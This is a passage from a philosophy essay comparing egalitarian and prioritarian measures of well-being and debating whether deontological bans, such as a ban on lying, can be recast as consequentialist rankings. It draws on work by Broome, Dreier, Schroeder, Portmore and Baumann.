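Now suppose an egalitarian starts with the average and reduces it for inequality. To measure the inequality in (9, 1), the egalitarian asks which equal distribution would be just as good, and answers (4, 4). Inequality has then cancelled out a fifth of the average, so its measure is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and the score for (9, 1) is

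5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.

There is no inequality in (4, 4), so its score is also 4, and the two distributions tie again.

The two formulas put all distributions among a fixed number of people in the same order. For any distribution, let m be the average well-being and let e be the level at which everyone could be equally well off without changing the sum of the square roots. If inequality is I = 1 − e/m, the egalitarian's score is m(1 − I) = e, which goes up exactly when the prioritarian's sum of square roots goes up. This measure of inequality behaves as it should, even though it is derived from the prioritarian's formula. It is zero when everyone is equally well off and rises when well-being moves from a worse-off person to a better-off one.

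Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that we should separate people's reasons for a social preference from its content. One person may favour a policy because it narrows a gap and another because it helps someone badly off, but the two may agree on every policy. He therefore doubts that the distinction between equality and priority is very relevant.

In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) agrees with him. Enflo thinks a theory of social welfare is meant both to explain what makes a population's situation better or worse and to evaluate particular populations. Egalitarians and prioritarians give different explanations, but Enflo argues that they can always share a method of evaluation.

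In one argument, Enflo proves that the minimal conditions that egalitarians and prioritarians must accept are equivalent. The egalitarian condition is that if two populations have the same size and total well-being, and differ only in how one pair of people fares, the population in which the pair is closer in well-being is better. The prioritarian condition is that a benefit of a given size does more good if it goes to the worse off of two people. The conditions are connected because giving the benefit to the worse-off person leaves the pair closer in well-being than giving it to the other, and the total is the same either way.

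Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, defends the distinction between egalitarianism and prioritarianism. He holds that only prioritarians value well-being in an additively separable way, meaning that total value is a sum in which each person's contribution depends only on how that person fares. He describes two alternatives that prioritarians must consider equally good, although egalitarians must prefer one of them.

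A prioritarian and an egalitarian who rank every outcome alike can still rank gambles differently. In gamble G, a fair coin decides whether two people both get 9 or both get 1. In gamble H, the coin decides which of them gets 9, and the other gets 1. The prioritarian uses the sum of the square roots, which is 6 or 2 in G, with an expected value of 4, and always 4 in H, so the prioritarian is indifferent. The egalitarian uses the average reduced for inequality, which is 9 or 1 in G, with an expected value of 5, and always 4 in H. The egalitarian therefore prefers G, in which neither person can end up worse off than the other.

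The two formulas agree about every sure distribution but not about gambles, like the directors who squared their counts. An egalitarian could remove this disagreement by multiplying the square root of the reduced average by the number of people. This gives the sum of the square roots, so the two formulas would agree about all gambles and about populations of any size. On Broome's definition, anyone who evaluated populations this way would no longer be an egalitarian, but Fleurbaey thinks a person can like both equality and separability.

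This is only partly a dispute about the word "egalitarian". Each person has the same chances in both gambles, but H guarantees that one will be worse off than the other. An egalitarian who is indifferent between G and H has to find something in H that exactly makes up for that inequality, such as the certainty that at least one person will do well. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence. Broome's argument gives egalitarians a good reason to prefer G, but it doesn't show that they must disagree with prioritarians about anything.

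Broome also doubts that prioritarianism is intelligible. The prioritarian in the example says that going from 4 to 9 is a bigger benefit than going from 1 to 4, but that the two count equally. One reason for doubt is that this claim requires a way of measuring benefits that doesn't depend on how much they count. Without one, we could just as well say that the two benefits are equal, and the prioritarian would be a utilitarian who measures well-being on a different scale.

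### Turning a ban into a goal

Egalitarians and prioritarians at least agree that they are evaluating outcomes, but many moral rules don't look like goals. For example, a ban on lying tells people what not to do, whatever the results.

Some philosophers think that we can turn even these rules into goals, and call this "consequentializing" a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, we do this by looking for a ranking of outcomes such that the rule "never choose an act if an alternative has a higher-ranked outcome" permits and forbids the same acts as the original theory in every possible situation. Jamie Dreier's simple recipe from 1993 is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and treat them as consequences. If a theory requires people to keep their promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

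*Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), divides the procedure into two steps. One is to count the act itself as part of its outcome. A lie doesn't cause itself in the way it causes mistrust, but the world that results from a lie includes the lie. The other is to let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person.

An absolute ban on lying shows why both steps are necessary. Suppose Nadia can prevent two colleagues from telling one lie each, but only by telling a lie herself. The ban forbids her to lie. If we give every lie a value of −1, lying leads to a total of −1 and refusing leads to −2, so Nadia should lie. If we instead give Nadia's lies a value of −3, she should refuse, but a colleague should then lie whenever this would prevent one of Nadia's lies, which the ban also forbids. So each person needs their own ranking, in which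 their own lies are especially bad.

Even −3 isn't enough, because Nadia could be in a position to prevent four lies. An absolute ban requires each person to give infinite disvalue to their own lies. If the ban also forbids Nadia to lie today to stop herself from lying twice tomorrow, she must give today's lie more disvalue than tomorrow's two together. We can avoid infinite numbers by ranking outcomes in two stages. Nadia first ranks every outcome in which she doesn't lie now above every outcome in which she does, and then ranks the outcomes within each group by whatever else matters.

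As long as Nadia always has some way to avoid lying, this ranking will never lead her to do anything the ban forbids. Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis is the more general claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about the moral status of every act.

The word "plausible" matters here. Campbell Brown points out that some theories allow dilemmas in which everything a person could do is wrong. An ordinary ranking can't reproduce this, because at least one of the available outcomes will have no other ranked above it. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson would allow circular rankings, in which every outcome has another above it.

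The procedure also works in reverse. A Kantian could hold that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises happiness, and would then agree with utilitarians about every act. Benjamin Sachs suggests the cruder method of writing a separate command for every act that a consequentialist theory requires or forbids. Shelly Kagan compared such a list to a shopping list. So if consequentializing proved that everyone is really a consequentialist, the reverse procedures would prove that everyone is also a Kantian.

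### One theory in two notations

In 2011 Dreier argued that a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In his view, all that matters in a moral theory is which acts it permits and forbids. His example is John Rawls, who held that equality helps make it right to bring about an outcome but doesn't make the outcome good. Someone else might say that equality is good, and that this is why it helps make the act right. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise that they disagree only about how to use the word "good".

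Dreier's more general reason comes from Philippa Foot. He suspects that our idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be separate from our idea of what we should choose. If he is right, to say that Nadia must not lie is to say that the outcome in which she doesn't lie is best relative to her.

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder argues that many non-consequentialists have good reasons for keeping the two ideas apart. He discusses a theory that Robert Nozick imagined, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can weigh one being's against another's, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who accepts this theory can sensibly call happiness good and treat the constraint as something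 else.

Such a person can also say that some acts are wrong despite their better outcomes. Schroeder gives the example of a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. In the consequentialized theory, this outcome ranks just below the permissible ones, along with the outcome of giving slightly too little to charity. Schroeder thinks "better-but-wrong" acts may deserve their own category, because they may call for different responses when we punish or forgive people.

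If Schroeder is right, two people can agree about every act without ranking outcomes alike. Suppose Nadia refuses to lie but believes that things would have gone better if she had lied. She may regret that she had to refuse. A colleague who accepts the two-stage ranking also refuses to lie in a similar situation, but has no such regret, because refusing brought about the outcome the colleague ranks highest. The two would always make the same choices, but they differ in what they wish had happened. A ban and its consequentialized version are therefore coextensive goals only if we ignore attitudes like hope and regret, or if the person who obeys the ban has the same attitudes as the person who accepts the ranking.

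People can also rank outcomes alike and disagree about acts. In an example from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, and things will be all right if you raise neither. If you raise only your left arm, the result will be dreadful. You are free to raise both, but you know that if you raise your left arm, you won't raise your right. Some philosophers think you shouldn't raise your left arm, because the result will be dreadful. Others think you should, because you ought to raise both. Both groups agree completely about which outcomes are better. This is a difficulty for Dreier, since it suggests that people can agree on the best outcome without agreeing on what to choose.

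Schroeder distinguishes Dreier's argument from two other reasons for consequentializing. One comes from Douglas Portmore, who thinks it improves a theory because the consequentialized version keeps the original's sensible verdicts and adds the attractive idea that people may always bring about the best outcome. Schroeder points out that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right, because if the two versions are the same theory, as Dreier holds, one can't be more attractive than the other.

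The remaining reason is convenience. Seth Lazar, for example, consequentializes his theory so that he can use decision theory to apply it under uncertainty. Schroeder accepts that this may be useful but thinks it has drawbacks. A Kantian who judges an act by the principle behind it may see no sense in asking how good it is to have a 50% chance of fulfilling a duty, but the consequentialist format makes this look like a question every theory must answer.

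Schroeder also gives the practical example of disability-adjusted life years. Health economists could build a concern for equality into this measure, and many of them think the distribution of health matters. But in an influential 1996 article on how to construct the measure, Christopher Murray proposed including ethical adjustments only where there was broad agreement, and left distribution out. The simplest formula became the default, although it didn't reflect what most people cared about.

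Schroeder concludes that none of the three arguments gives committed non-consequentialists a reason to revise their theories. That seems right about Dreier's argument, which depends on what he calls a hunch about the meaning of "good".

### Gimmicks and rival scientific theories

Nozick dismissed this sort of manoeuvre as gimmicky in 1974, and many philosophers have shared his suspicion. In the lying example, we assigned infinite badness to Nadia's lie because the ban forbade it, not because we found that badness by examining the outcomes. Paul Hurley says that the ranking in such a theory can be "an explanatory fifth wheel". E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made the related objection much earlier that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking promises is wrong.

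The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this charge doesn't damage Dreier's view, since he thinks the choice between notations is arbitrary. It is more serious for Portmore, who thinks the consequentialist version gives the true explanation. He replies that he starts with judgements about both which outcomes people should prefer and which acts are right, and adjusts them until they fit together, rather than working backwards from the verdicts. His independent reason for ranking one's own wrongs differently from other people's is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

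Baumann defends the consequentialized theories by comparing them with rival theories in science. W. V. Quine argued that two scientific theories could fit all the same observations and still disagree. Franz Dietrich and Christian List first pointed out the parallel with ethics, where verdicts about particular acts take the place of observations. Two moral theories can fit all the same verdicts but explain them in incompatible ways.

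Philosophers of science have recipes for producing rival theories too. André Kukla's recipe takes any theory and adds that it holds only when someone is observing, and that the universe follows different laws the rest of the time. No observation could refute the new theory, but scientists wouldn't take it seriously. In a later chapter, *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann argues that consequentialized theories are much more respectable, because Amartya Sen and John Broome had already used similar ideas for other purposes and because these theories offer substantial explanations of what makes acts right. Even if someone found a theory by copying another theory's verdicts, someone else could have reached it independently.

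Baumann admits that such a simple and powerful recipe can seem too good to be true, so he thinks it important to have examples that don't rely on any such recipe. He finds one in Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, which argues at length that the best versions of three moral traditions agree.

The comparison with science is helpful but imperfect. Kukla's theory and the ordinary one differ on what happens in an empty room, so at most one of them is right, even if nobody can check. A ban on lying and its consequentialized version give the same verdict on every possible act and differ only on what makes lying wrong. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about what makes it wrong has to believe that moral explanations can be true or false even when no verdict depends on them, and that one of two necessarily equivalent things can explain something the other doesn't.

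In *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, Baumann (2022) uses such cases to challenge moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Realists who think only one of the explanations is true have to say how anyone could find out which. They could reply that moral philosophers, like scientists, can choose between theories partly by their simplicity and unity. But these standards may not favour either side in the case of lying, because the ban is simpler to state, while the consequentialist version explains every duty in the same way.

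### Different explanations and different worth

If Dreier is right, people whose aims would lead to the same choices in every possible situation have the same aim, much as Stalnaker thought they have the same desire. A prioritarian and an egalitarian who both used the sum of square roots would then share an aim, so neither could have the better aim. An egalitarian who preferred gamble G would have a different aim.

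If Baumann is right, two such aims can rest on different theories, at most one of which is true. It doesn't follow that one aim has more worth. Suppose prioritarianism is true, and two officials use the sum of square roots to divide a health budget. One thinks that benefits matter more to people who are badly off. The other thinks that gaps between people are unfair. The second official is wrong about why their decisions are right, but this seems to be a philosophical mistake, not a moral failing. Hausman (2015), in a third article called *Equality versus Priority*, gives a reason to think the officials have more in common than their theories suggest. He considers the choice between the two views misconceived. In his view, inequalities ultimately matter because of a commitment to people's equal moral status, and that commitment can make someone resemble a prioritarian in some circumstances.

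Like other coextensive goals, the two aims are equally useful if the officials hold them only as means. But the officials' reasons can affect what they welcome, even when they make the same choices. Suppose the better-off person in (9, 1) becomes ill and the distribution falls to (1, 1). Both officials think this is worse, since the prioritarian's sum of square roots falls from 4 to 2 and the egalitarian's average, reduced for inequality, falls from 4 to 1. The prioritarian sees nothing good in the change, while the egalitarian thinks it is better in one respect, because the inequality has gone. Critics of egalitarianism find this attitude repellent. The egalitarian can answer that being glad an unfairness has ended is different from being glad someone is ill. Their disagreement is about the worth of an attitude, which the ranking of outcomes doesn't include.

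The difference in worth is clearest in a case that Christopher Howard uses against consequentialized theories. The mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Suppose two people refuse, one because the sixth stranger is not a thing to be used, and the other because they don't want to be a killer. Most people would think much better of the first. Howard argues that anyone who explains why killing is wrong by the agent's preferences about outcomes has to give the second, self-indulgent reason. If so, accepting the consequentialist version of the ban on killing would make a person's aim worse.

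Portmore replies that the explanation can have more than one step. The stranger's value gives you a duty of respect, the duty gives you a reason to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill, and this preference explains why killing is wrong. Someone who believes this account, correct or not, can refuse to kill out of concern for the stranger, while a Kantian who rejects it can refuse mainly to avoid doing wrong themselves. So to tell whether a person's aim is admirable, we have to know whether they care about the stranger, which we can't learn from the theory they accept.
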